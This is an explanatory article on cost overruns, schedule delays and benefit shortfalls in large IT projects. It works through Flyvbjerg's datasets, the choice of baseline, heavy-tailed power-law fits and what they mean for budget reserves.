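# Cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in large IT and digital projects: what reference class forecasting shows

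## What counts as an overrun, a delay or a benefit shortfall

An IT project builds, buys, replaces or connects software and computing systems. The term includes what governments call digital projects, such as a tax authority moving its accounts to new software or a hospital group replacing its patient record system. Large IT projects have a reputation for costing more than promised, finishing late and delivering less than their backers forecast. Researchers have proposed reference class forecasting as one remedy, and governments have tried it. It predicts the outcome of a new project from the recorded outcomes of similar finished ones.

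Whether large IT projects deserve their bad reputation depends partly on how overruns, delays and shortfalls are calculated. The same project can look like a mild disappointment or a disaster, depending on which estimate it is measured against. Several of the largest datasets come from a group around Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, so it makes sense to learn that group's conventions first. They are mostly sensible, though each leaves something out.

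### Cost

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, define cost overrun as the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost, in local currency, in constant prices and against a consistent baseline. The handiest way to write it is as a ratio:

cost overrun = actual cost / estimated cost

A project whose ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.0 finished on budget. One at 1.5 cost 50 percent more than the estimate, and one at 0.8 cost 20 percent less. Some papers subtract 1 and give the result as a percentage, which can be confused with the ratio itself. A project that cost 200 percent of its budget has a ratio of 2.0, while one that went 200 percent over its budget has a ratio of 3.0.

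"Constant prices" means prices with inflation taken out. Suppose a board approves a system at 100 million, the work takes five years, the bills add up to 130 million, and general prices rise by 20 percent over that time. In the prices of the year of approval, the system cost about 108 million, so the overrun is 1.08 rather than 1.3. (A more careful calculation would deflate each year's spending separately.) Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier work on roads and railways in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* and named the mixture of inflated and constant prices as the main reason why average overruns differ from study to study.

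The ratio covers only the cost of delivering the system. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), which covers 5,392 IT projects, excludes maintenance, operations and later reinvestment. Interest on loans is usually excluded too. For software, the excluded costs are large. The trade site OrangeSlices AI relayed figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, for 21 defence IT programmes over three years. Operating and maintaining systems took 70 percent of the money, 6.4 billion dollars, and developing and modernising them took 30 percent. A system can therefore finish with a ratio of exactly 1.0 and still cost its owner far more over its life than planned.

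Cancelled projects are also missing from the data, because organisations seldom track a final figure for projects they have abandoned. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the record worse. That is probably right, though their data cannot show how much worse.

The size of an overrun also depends on whether the estimate includes contingency, the reserve for surprises. The estimates in the 2022 IT dataset were typically "most likely" figures with little contingency, at most about 15 percent. If a team expects to spend 100, the board approves 115 to be safe, and the project costs 115, the final cost is 1.0 times the approved budget but 1.15 times the team's estimate. Two datasets that treat contingency differently would therefore show overruns 15 percentage points apart for the same project.

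### Time and benefits

Schedule overrun is likewise the actual duration divided by the estimated duration. Unlike a count of months, the ratio shows how large a delay is relative to the plan. A year's delay gives an overrun of 1.5 on a project planned for two years, but only 1.1 on one planned for ten. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) measure duration from the final investment decision, when the decision maker commits to the project, until the result goes live. The go-live date is fairly obvious for a bridge, but somebody has to choose it for a system that one department starts using in its second year and the last department in its fifth.

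For benefits, the ratio is actual over estimated benefits, so a ratio below 1 means a shortfall. If a hypothetical payroll system is expected to save 10 million in its first year but saves 6 million, the ratio is 0.6 and the benefit shortfall is 40 percent. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) report an average ratio of 0.66 for rail projects, which means that passenger numbers were on average about a third below forecast.

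Ideally, researchers would count benefits over a project's whole life, but hardly anyone has such data, so they use the first year of operation instead. This may understate the benefits of projects that start slowly. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that projects with a poor first year mostly stay below forecast. Their example is the Channel Tunnel, where train passengers more than five years after opening numbered 45 percent of the forecast for the opening year, and never caught up. That is a decent defence of the first-year measure for railways, but their dataset covers eight kinds of public investment, from dams to bus lines, and does not include IT. It therefore doesn't show whether a new computer system that disappoints in its first year will continue to do so. Benefit data are also generally poorer than cost data. Flyvbjerg and Bester had to discard about half of the benefit data they collected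 because of its quality, compared with a quarter of the cost data.

### The choice of baseline

Estimates tend to grow between the first idea and the signed contract. The size of an overrun can therefore depend as much on the baseline, the estimate that the final cost is divided by, as on anything that happens during the work. In an invented example, a project's estimated cost is 60 million in the early business case and 100 million at the final investment decision. The buyer awards the contract at 120 million, and the final cost is 180 million, all in constant prices.

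| Baseline | Estimate (millions) | Final cost (millions) | Cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early business case | 60 | 180 | 3.0 |
| Final investment decision | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Contract award | 120 | 180 | 1.5 |

All three ratios are correct. Flyvbjerg's group would record 1.8 because it uses the budget at the final investment decision as its baseline. The group wants to learn whether the people who approved the project had good information at the time, and a later budget can't show that. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, made several criticisms of the group's work on transport costs, including that this baseline inflates overruns. They wanted to use the budget at contract award instead. In their reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded that contract award is the right baseline for judging contractors, and an early business case for judging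 early business cases.

So this part of the dispute looks solvable. A ratio of 1.8 in one study and 1.5 in another doesn't show that the first study's projects went worse if the two studies use different baselines. Measuring from contract award doesn't always give the lower ratio, either, because bidders sometimes bid low to win the work. If the winner of the invented contract had bid 90 million, the ratio from contract award would be 2.0.

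Real projects show swings of similar size. In Cantarelli and colleagues' Dutch transport data, estimates rose by an average of 63.4 percent between the first figure and the formal decision to build, and by another 19.7 percent before construction started. During construction, costs fell 4.5 percent below the latest estimate. If these averages are chained together (roughly, because they do not all come from the same projects), a project first priced at 100 goes to 163, then 196, and finishes at 187. Its final cost is nearly 1.9 times the first estimate and about 1.14 times the estimate at the formal decision, but slightly below the estimate at the start of construction.

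The formal decision may also come after the real one. Politicians and managers often commit themselves earlier, in ways they cannot easily undo, and the later vote ratifies their choice. In two case studies that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, the overrun was four to five times as large when measured from this earlier, informal decision. They still used the formal date, because the informal one is almost impossible to identify across many projects. Figures that start from the final investment decision therefore understate how far costs drifted from what people expected when they actually committed.

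A different complaint came from the managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. They objected to overrun figures that included the cost of design changes politicians had approved after the decision to build, for instance to protect the environment, and asked for a later baseline that included those changes. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003), in *Megaprojects and Risk*, understood why the managers would not want to answer for costs outside their control, but kept the original baseline, which was the right choice for judging the decision. Still, the managers' objection matters even more for software, where buyers readily add functions during the project. A cost ratio of 1.8 may mean that the planned system cost 80 percent more than expected, or that the buyer got a bigger system than the one in the plan, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell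 which.

Another hazard with official figures is that the baseline can change. Government agencies sometimes replace a project's cost, schedule and performance goals partway through, which is called "rebaselining". If the managers of the invented project had reset its budget to 170 million shortly before the end, it would have finished at 1.06 times its budget. GAO accepts that there can be honest reasons for a reset, such as a budget cut or a change in what the law requires, but warns that agencies can also use it to hide overruns and delays. For *Information Technology* (2008), GAO surveyed the managers of 180 projects drawn at random from 778 major federal IT projects, and estimated that about 48 percent of such projects had been rebaselined. Most agencies tightened their rules in the following years, but in 2020 GAO found that 11 of 16 selected mission-critical IT acquisitions had been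 rebaselined during development.

Other official figures measure change only from a recent date. In 2025 GAO reported that 14 of 24 large defence IT programmes had seen changes in cost or schedule since January 2023. This helps a congressional committee follow the programmes from year to year, but it does not give the overrun from the final investment decision for any programme that began before that date.

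### Mean, median and tail

The ratios of many projects can be summarized by their mean or their median. If nine of ten projects with equal budgets finish exactly on budget (1.0) and one costs six times its budget (6.0), the mean ratio is (9 × 1.0 + 6.0) / 10 = 1.5. The median, which is the middle value when the ratios are put in order, is 1.0.

The projects in this group ran 50 percent over budget on average, although no single project ran over by 50 percent. The median shows what usually happens, but a finance ministry that pays for all ten projects needs the mean, because it budgeted for ten units and has to pay fifteen.

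The 80th percentile, or P80, is the level that 80 percent of projects do not exceed. In the invented group, P50, P80 and even P90 are all 1.0, and P95 is 6.0. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare large values are. Some earlier IT studies asked managers to rate budget performance on a five-point scale. Such a scale cannot record the size of an overrun like the tenth project's, which accounts for the group's entire overrun.

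The example exaggerates the real pattern, but not wildly. Among the 4,677 projects in the 2022 IT dataset with both an estimated and an actual cost, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a mean ratio of actual to estimated cost of 1.8 and a median of 1.0. The typical project finished close to its budget, and a minority with extreme overruns raised the mean.

That mean is an average of ratios, so a tiny project counts as much as a huge one. Suppose the nine projects that finished on budget had budgets of 100 million each and the one that overran had a budget of 1 million. The mean ratio would still be 1.5, but the ten together would have cost 906 million against a budget of 901 million, an overrun of less than 1 percent. A mean of 1.8 therefore does not by itself show that organisations spent 80 percent more on IT than they had planned.

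### Two ways to forecast, and the positions in dispute

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the project, such as its tasks, team and foreseeable obstacles, while those who take the outside view ignore these details and look at what happened to similar projects in the past. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared, and the expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known the relevant facts but had not used them. Kahneman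 and Tversky called this habit the planning fallacy, and it has been studied in a number of experiments. Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a set of comparable finished projects (the reference class), works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

People who accept these definitions still disagree about the record and its causes. Some hold that IT is riskier than almost any other kind of project because of its extreme cases. Others think loose definitions and unrepresentative samples make the record look worse than it is. Among those who accept that the overruns are real, some blame optimism, saying that planners believe their own inside view. Others blame deception, saying that promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg treats the two explanations as complementary,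 with deception explaining more as political pressure rises, while Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say the choice between error and lie is a false one. A further explanation is complexity, in which a fault in one component spreads to the others that depend on it. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues called behavioural bias the root cause of overruns and listed explanations by complexity as bad practice, but four years later Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed dependence between components as a possible source of the extreme overruns in IT.

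## How IT compares with other kinds of project on cost

The best argument for putting IT in a separate risk class is how far its worst projects overrun. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner made this argument in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, and Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* reproduces long passages from it. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's database, IT projects that overran by at least half went 447 percent over budget on average. No other kind of project, including nuclear power stations and the Olympic Games, had as high an average among overruns of that size. If this is right, a manager who moves from office buildings to software takes on a different sort of risk. The software budget will probably hold, but if it doesn't, experience with buildings gives little idea of how large the overrun could be.

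IT stands out less on other measures. Its average overrun is high but not the highest, and large overruns are rarer in IT than in railways, tunnels or bridges.

### The record from 2011 to 2022

The group's earliest large IT dataset covered 1,471 very big projects, which cost 167 million dollars on average and 33 billion at most. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared their budgets with their final costs in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*. Public agencies ran 92 percent of the projects, and 83 percent were in the United States, but the private and European projects had similar results. The mean cost overrun was 27 percent, which is unremarkable for large projects of any kind. But one project in six was an outlier, and these outliers had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and an average schedule overrun of almost 70 percent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier called them black swans,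 Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact events that seem predictable only afterwards.

The overruns were concentrated in a minority of projects. The sixth that ran 200 percent over budget would have put the mean overrun at 33 percent even if all the others had finished on budget. Since the actual mean was 27 percent, the other five-sixths must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average.

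The article opens with Levi Strauss, the clothing company, which planned to replace a patchwork of incompatible national systems with a single one from the software firm SAP for less than $5 million. During the switchover, the company could not fill orders and closed its three American distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. The charge was nearly forty times the budget, but much of it seems to reflect damage to the business rather than the cost of the system, so it isn't strictly a cost overrun. The example still helps the case for treating IT as a separate risk, because a failed IT project can disrupt its owner's existing business in a way that a late bridge rarely does, and cost ratios don't capture that damage.

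*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covered 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The data came from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by GAO and its counterparts abroad, and public bodies' own documents. The average project had an initial budget of 130 million dollars and lasted 35 months. The typical project finished on budget but took 24 percent longer than planned.

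In this study, too, a minority of projects had the large overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg estimated that if costs followed a bell curve, about 99 projects in 100 would finish between 30 percent under budget and 25 percent over. Instead, 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent, roughly fifty times as many as expected under a bell curve. The median overrun among these outliers was 130 percent. The figure of 200 percent from a year earlier was a mean, so the two do not conflict. However, 25 percent is a low threshold for what most people would call a black swan, and a railway that finished 30 percent over budget would also exceed it. The 18 percent figure therefore shows that IT costs depart from a bell curve, but it isn't enough to compare IT with railways.

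Average cost risk rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional year of duration, so a five-year project would carry about 17 points more risk than a one-year project. Long projects also tend to be large and complicated, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of time from those other effects. The share of outliers varied with the kind of system, from 21 percent of online government services to 41 percent of data management projects. More surprisingly, about a quarter of projects using standard software, which the buyer configures, were outliers, compared with 18 percent of projects using software written to order.

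The mean of 1.8 and median of 1.0 in the 2022 IT dataset come from a broader collection, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled from two sources. They approached 367 firms, some through personal contacts and some cold, and 29 agreed to share their records. These records covered 2,739 projects at 872 companies, because some of the 29 were software suppliers or consultancies that included their clients' projects. The other 2,653 projects came from freedom of information requests to the US government. Federal agencies must file cost estimates for their IT projects with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, and later report what they spent. All the projects finished between 2002 and 2014.

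The team took data only from firms that formally tracked both estimates and results. It suspects that such firms run better projects than most. If so, projects in general have a worse record than those in the dataset. That is plausible, but nobody knows how projects went at the 338 firms that did not take part.

These projects were far smaller than the ones from 2011. Half had estimates of 700,000 dollars or less, in 2015 prices. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, whereas earlier, smaller studies had mostly found more overruns. Roughly one project in nine cost more than twice its estimate. Public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, but the medians were 1.0 and 0.9, so the difference between the sectors comes almost entirely from projects with large overruns.

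The means also differed by type of system, from 1.3 for enterprise resource planning (software that runs a company's accounts, orders and stock from one database) to 2.2 for supply chain systems. The figure for enterprise resource planning is hard to reconcile with the 2012 finding about standard software, because companies mostly buy these systems as standard packages. The two samples differ so much in project size and type of owner that it is hard to say which result to trust.

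A single project can move averages like these. The largest ratio in the dataset, 280, comes from a job to customise workflow software that was budgeted at 1,500 dollars and ended up costing 425,000. Without that job, the mean for private projects would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2.

Small projects alone probably don't explain the high average. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects into three groups by size, the groups had similar tails. The overruns were also large in money, at least for public agencies, which expected to spend an average of 8.8 million dollars per project and spent 15.7 million, about 1.8 times as much. (The two averages cover slightly different sets of projects, and one system that cost 4.4 billion dollars accounts for about a tenth of the spending.) The overruns did not change measurably over the 13 years.

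In all three datasets, most IT projects stay close to budget and a minority overrun enormously. This is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate teams would be. Flyvbjerg and Budzier worked on all three datasets, and American public projects make up most of the first and about half of the last, so many projects may appear more than once.

### Twenty-three kinds of project side by side

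Showing whether IT is worse than other kinds of project requires measuring them all in the same way. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) did this for IT and 22 other types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. They tested and rejected the hypothesis that IT carries the same cost risk as other projects. IT had the fattest tail of the 23 types, and was the only one whose fitted curve implied an infinite mean.

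Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed four existing explanations for IT's high cost risk: the field is immature, software is intangible, its goals are ambiguous, and the people affected resist it. The data neither proved these explanations nor ruled them out. They added two of their own: IT projects are too often bespoke (made to order for one buyer), and the people in charge decide too fast. If bespoke work explains the risk, it is odd that standard software did worse than bespoke software in the public projects of 2012.

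The averages for the 23 types come from the 2026 paper on modular building by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, which covers 11,011 projects. The team took its figures from owners' accounts and public documents such as audit reports. It rejected interviews, questionnaires and newspaper stories, and left out any type with fewer than ten projects. All the ratios are in constant prices and use the final investment decision as the baseline. Eleven of the types are enough to show the pattern.

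| Type of project | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun | Share above 1.5 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0 |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2 |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37.3 |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3 |
| Buildings | 186 | 1.58 | 28.5 |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27.2 |
| Tunnels | 69 | 1.36 | 27.5 |
| Bridges | 61 | 1.26 | 21.3 |
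| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0 |
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4 |

IT has the fifth-highest mean cost overrun of the 23 project types. Its exact rank matters little, because the mean is 0.02 higher for hydroelectric dams and 0.02 lower for other dams. The mean for IT is well above those for roads, rail and bridges. A buyer who judged by the mean alone would conclude that an IT project is about as risky as a dam.

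IT drops from fifth to fifteenth in the last column. Only 18.3 percent of IT projects overran by more than half, a smaller share than in 14 of the other types. Some of those 14 gaps are too small to be meaningful. For example, 13 of the 61 bridges overran by more than half, and if two of them had stayed under that threshold, bridges would rank below IT. But by a rough calculation, chance is unlikely to explain the gap for seven of the types: rail, buildings, aerospace, hydroelectric dams, nuclear power, nuclear storage and the Olympics.

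Of the 5,651 non-IT projects taken together, 17.9 percent overran by more than half, nearly the same share as for IT. But more than a third of these are road projects, which rarely overrun by that much. Without them, the share rises to 22.6 percent, clearly above IT's.

Yet the mean for all 5,651 projects is 1.31, against 1.73 for IT. IT projects overrun badly about as often as other projects, or less often, but they still cost more on average relative to their budgets. So either the typical IT project overruns by more than the typical road or railway, or the IT projects that overrun badly do so by much more than the bad roads and railways.

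### What the other four-fifths must have cost

The average overrun among the bad projects is enough to decide between these possibilities. In October 2025, Flyvbjerg testified before the Gallant Commission, Quebec's public inquiry into SAAQclic, the troubled online platform of the province's car insurance and licensing agency. According to the summary of his testimony in the press notice *SAAQclic fiasco* (2025), he said that one in five IT projects exceeds its budget by an average of 450 percent.

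The one in five can be combined with the shares in the table only if both use the same threshold, and the summary gives none. A threshold of 25 percent over budget, as in the 2012 public sector study, would mix two different groups. The figure probably comes from the 2023 book, though. According to a passage quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18 percent of IT projects overrun by more than 50 percent in real terms, and those projects overrun by 447 percent on average. The longer extracts in Friedemann confirm that the book's figures exclude inflation and are measured from the final investment decision. The book and the table therefore use the same threshold (a ratio of 1.5), price basis and baseline.

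An overrun of 447 percent is a ratio of 5.47. The overall mean combines the bad projects and the rest, each weighted by its share, where r is the mean ratio of the rest:

1.73 = (0.1826 × 5.47) + (0.8174 × r)

The first product is almost exactly 1.00, so the second is about 0.73. Dividing that by 0.8174 gives an r of about 0.89, which means the four-fifths of IT projects that avoided a large overrun finished, on average, roughly 10 percent under budget.

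The exact figure is uncertain. If a fifth of projects averaged 450 percent over budget, as in the rounded numbers from the Quebec testimony, the rest averaged 21 percent under. The book and the 2026 table may also use slightly different versions of the database. It is still fairly safe to say that the rest averaged under budget. For them to have averaged exactly on budget, the bad projects would have had to average 400 percent over instead of 447. The same calculation on the 2011 dataset also put the better projects under budget, by 8 percent.

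The book gives the average overrun of the bad cases for nuclear power and the Olympics too, so the same sum works for them.

| Type of project | Mean, all projects | Share above 1.5 (percent) | Mean of projects above 1.5 | Implied mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 1.73 | 18.3 | 5.47 | 0.89 |
| Nuclear power | 2.20 | 54.6 | 3.04 | 1.19 |
| Olympic Games | 2.57 | 76.2 | 3.00 | 1.19 |

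IT projects have more extreme cost overruns than other kinds of project, but their typical overrun is no worse. Nuclear power projects usually go over budget, often by a lot, and those with large overruns cost about three times the estimate on average. Those that avoid a large overrun still finish about 19 percent over budget. Most IT projects avoid a large overrun, but those that don't cost more than five times the estimate on average. The Olympic figure is based on only five Games.

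A project can come in under budget because its owner cut its funding, which seems to be common in IT, so the average ratio of 0.89 is not good evidence of thrift. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of all public IT projects had suffered budget cuts over the previous four years, by 75 percent on average, and called these "starved projects". A project that loses three-quarters of its funding and delivers a fraction of what its users expected has a cost ratio of about 0.25, which lowers the average just as a well-run project's savings would. Some of the four-fifths were surely good projects that cost a little less than planned, but others may have been failures that cost less because their funding was cut, and cost ratios alone do not show which were which.

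The spread of overruns makes it hard to set a budget reserve for IT projects. A reserve of 20 percent would cover the average overrun among nuclear plants outside the worst group. Most IT projects would not need it, but it would cover little of the overrun on one that reached five times its estimate.

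## The few extreme overruns and the statistics of the tail

To set a reserve for bad IT projects, a budget office needs to know how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in their 2022 study of IT costs that large overruns follow a power law. This means that whenever the ratio of actual to estimated cost doubles, the number of projects above it falls to the same fraction of its previous value, about 0.4 in the IT data. Of 100 projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about 41 would cost more than four times, 16 more than eight times and 7 more than sixteen times.

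The tails of many everyday quantities thin out much faster. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that even the most extreme adult heights differ from the average by no more than a factor of about two. The sizes of towns and cities are closer to a power law, and so are IT overruns if the 2022 study is right. The average American town or city had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, but this average is of little use because so many Americans live in a few huge cities.

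### How the team fitted the curve

The power law has this density, which gives the relative frequency of projects near each value of x:

f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α), for x > x₀

Here x is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, and x₀ is the lower bound, the ratio above which the power law applies. The exponent α sets how steeply the curve falls, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The formula does not cover projects below x₀, so the claim concerns only the worst projects.

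The team followed a recipe from Clauset and colleagues, who had shown that the older habit of drawing a straight line through a plot on logarithmic scales can give badly wrong exponents. For a given lower bound, their estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₀) + … + ln(xₙ/x₀)]

where n is the number of projects above the bound. Three projects with ratios of 3, 4 and 12 and a lower bound of 2 would give 1 + 3/2.89, or about 2.04. The team began with a lower bound of 1.0, which takes in every project that went over budget, and got an exponent of 3.2.

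The team then replaced that initial bound with each possible lower bound in turn, refitted the curve, and measured the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). The gap was smallest at a lower bound of 2.0, where the exponent was 2.3, which gives a density of 0.65 × (x / 2.0)^(−2.3).

To see how much the result depended on which projects happened to be in the sample, the team bootstrapped its data, drawing 5,000 new random samples from it and fitting each one. The exponent was fairly stable, averaging 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lower bound, which marks where the tail begins, was much less certain. It averaged 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the number of projects above it averaged 791 with a standard deviation of 485.

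The fourth step tests whether a power law is plausible. The computer generates many artificial datasets from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to each. The p-value is the share of these datasets that fit their own curve worse than the real data fit theirs. It was 0.27 with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and 0.18 with the Anderson-Darling statistic, which gives more weight to the tail. Clauset and colleagues reject a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below, so the IT data pass. However, they take a pass to mean only that a power law is plausible, while the title of the 2022 article presents it as a discovery.

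Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, object that the method used to test the IT data can reject a power law even in data simulated from one, because of how it chooses the lower bound. This isn't much of a worry here, because the flaw would have made the IT data more likely to fail the test, and they passed it.

Finally, the team compared the power law with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve. The lognormal also has a long right tail, but its mean and variance are always finite, while those of a power law can be infinite. The team fitted a lognormal by the same steps and rejected it, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. Vuong's test, which compares the two curves directly, also favoured the power law (p below 0.001).

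The data clearly rule out a bell curve, but they are much less able to separate a power law from a very wide lognormal. The team compared the distributions on all projects with a ratio above 1.0, where the power law has an exponent of 3.2, and not on those above 2.0, where it has the exponent the team adopted. The lognormal fit was also very unstable. In the bootstrap samples its log-mean averaged −11.95 with a standard deviation of 17.18, and its scale averaged 3.42 with a standard deviation of 1.97. A lognormal with those average values is almost a power law for large overruns, because its effective exponent rises only from about 2.2 at a ratio of 10 to 2.4 at a ratio of 100.

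### Two numbers called alpha

The exponent of 2.3 is easy to confuse with the α of 1 or below that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported for IT three years later, in their 2025 comparison of 23 project types. The same group used the letter α for a different quantity in each article, so the lower figure does not mean that their estimate of the exponent fell.

The 2022 figure is the exponent of the density, the formula given above. The 2025 figure is the tail index, the exponent in the rule for the chance of exceeding a given ratio. Adding up the density from x to infinity reduces the exponent by one:

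chance of exceeding x, given that the project exceeds x₀ = (x / x₀)^(−(α − 1))

So a density exponent of 2.3 corresponds to a tail index of 1.3. The two articles still differ, since 1.3 is above 1, but by far less than the printed numbers do. The distinction matters because the thresholds for a finite mean and a finite variance are also one higher for the density exponent than for the tail index.

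| Density exponent (2022 article) | Tail index (2025 and 2026 articles) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Above 2 | Finite | Finite |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | Infinite |
| 2 or below | 1 or below | Infinite | Infinite |

By its main fit, the 2022 article puts IT in the middle row. The 2025 article puts it in the bottom one.

### What the fit predicts

Turning the curve into a forecast for all IT projects also requires the share of projects with a ratio above 2.0, which is 10.6 percent. *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that, of 4,677 projects, 1,870 had a ratio above 1.0 and 495 had a ratio above 2.0. The 2022 article gave the share above 2.0 as 26.5 percent of "the observations", but that figure is 495 divided by 1,870, so it is a share of only the projects that went over budget.

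The chance that a project costs more than ten times its estimate is then

0.106 × (10 / 2)^(−1.3) = 0.106 × 0.123 = 0.013

or 1.3 percent, which would be about 61 of the 4,677 projects. This is slightly too low, because the real ratios above 10 lie above the fitted line.

For a bell curve, the answer depends on its standard deviation. *Double Whammy* (2013), a paper on an earlier sample of IT projects, gives a mean overrun of 26.74 percent and a standard deviation of 82.23 percent, or about 1.27 and 0.82 as ratios. The 2022 sample has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The table compares the power law with bell curves that have these means and standard deviations.

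| Ratio of actual to estimated cost | Power-law fit (percent of projects above) | Bell curve, earlier sample (percent above) | Bell curve, 2022 sample (percent above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 19 | 49 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.0003 | 35 |
| 10 | 1.3 | practically 0 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.16 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Neither bell curve fits the data. The narrower one implies that no project should ever reach ten times its estimate. The wider one allows for such projects only because the extreme cases have inflated its standard deviation, and it makes them far too common. It also implies that 42 percent of projects have a negative cost. The narrower curve is the more dangerous one for a manager to assume because it makes the budget look safe.

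The fit matches the largest overruns quite well. By the formula, one project in a sample of 4,677 should exceed a ratio of about 236, and the largest ratio in the data was 280. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the expected maximum grows with the number of projects to the power of 0.77, so a sample ten times as large should have a maximum about six times as high. They therefore warn that an overrun larger than any yet seen will come sooner or later.

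For the same reason, small samples tend to miss the tail. Several earlier studies of IT overruns that the team reviewed had fewer than 100 projects. If 1.3 percent of projects exceed ten times their estimates, a study of 75 projects has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, which could lead researchers to report in good faith that IT overruns are moderate.

### Budgeting with an infinite variance or an infinite mean

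The average of any list of real projects is finite. In practice, "infinite mean" describes an average that doesn't settle down as more cases come in, because larger and larger ones keep pulling it up. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, grant that the amount of money in the world is limited, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data on large losses better than the alternatives. They list tail indices of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risks.

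An infinite variance with a finite mean, the result of the 2022 fit, is milder. There is a correct average reserve, and an organisation with enough projects would eventually find it. For a tail index a above 1, the projects beyond the lower bound have a mean ratio of

x₀ × a / (a − 1) = 2.0 × 1.3 / 0.3 ≈ 8.7

Since these projects are 10.6 percent of the total, they contribute about 0.92 of the overall mean of 1.8, or about half.

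This figure changes a lot when the index changes slightly. With an index of 1.2 the mean ratio of the tail would be 12, and with 1.1 it would be 22. More data also improves the estimate very slowly. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many projects if overruns follow a bell curve, but about twenty times as many if the tail index is 1.3. An IT department with ten years of records would then need two hundred years of them to halve the error in its average overrun. A department that has kept to its budgets for a decade may just not have had an extreme overrun yet.

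If the mean is infinite, no reserve based on an average is large enough, and pooling many projects in one fund doesn't make the total predictable. Chen and Wang advise analysts who can't exclude this case to use methods based on the ranking of the data, such as percentiles, which are finite whatever the tail index is. In the 2022 fit, P90 is about 2.1 times the estimate, P95 about 3.6 times and P99 about 12 times. A budget holder can decide which of these levels to fund without knowing whether the mean is finite. Reference class forecasters also derive their uplifts from percentiles.

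Research on power cuts, whose costs can also have an infinite mean, offers another way round the problem. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) averages the logarithms of the costs, because that average is finite for any tail index. For IT projects that cost more than twice their estimates, this method gives a typical ratio of cost to estimate of 4.3 if the index is 1.3 and 5.4 if it is 1.0. The ratio is stable enough for comparing groups of projects, but it is unsuitable for setting a budget because the owner has to pay the actual cost.

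An owner can also limit the tail by stopping projects. If a company ended every project that reached ten times its estimate, the projects that pass twice their estimates would average 4.6 times their estimates with a tail index of 1.3 and 5.2 times with an index of 1.0. These averages are close, even though without the limit the first would be finite and the second infinite. With a limit of 100 times the estimate, they would be 6.6 and 9.8. Chen and Wang warn that capping an infinite-mean model can mislead because the result depends on the limit. Stopping projects at ten times their estimates is also expensive, because the company spends ten times its budget and gets no system.

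### Is the mean really infinite?

In their 2022 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues first say that the mean can be estimated because the exponent, 2.3, is above 2. In the discussion, however, they write that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist". They base this stronger claim on a check in which they raised the lower bound from 1 to 45. The exponent tended to fall as the bound rose, and it was below 2 (a tail index below 1) for bounds between 7.1 and 18.8.

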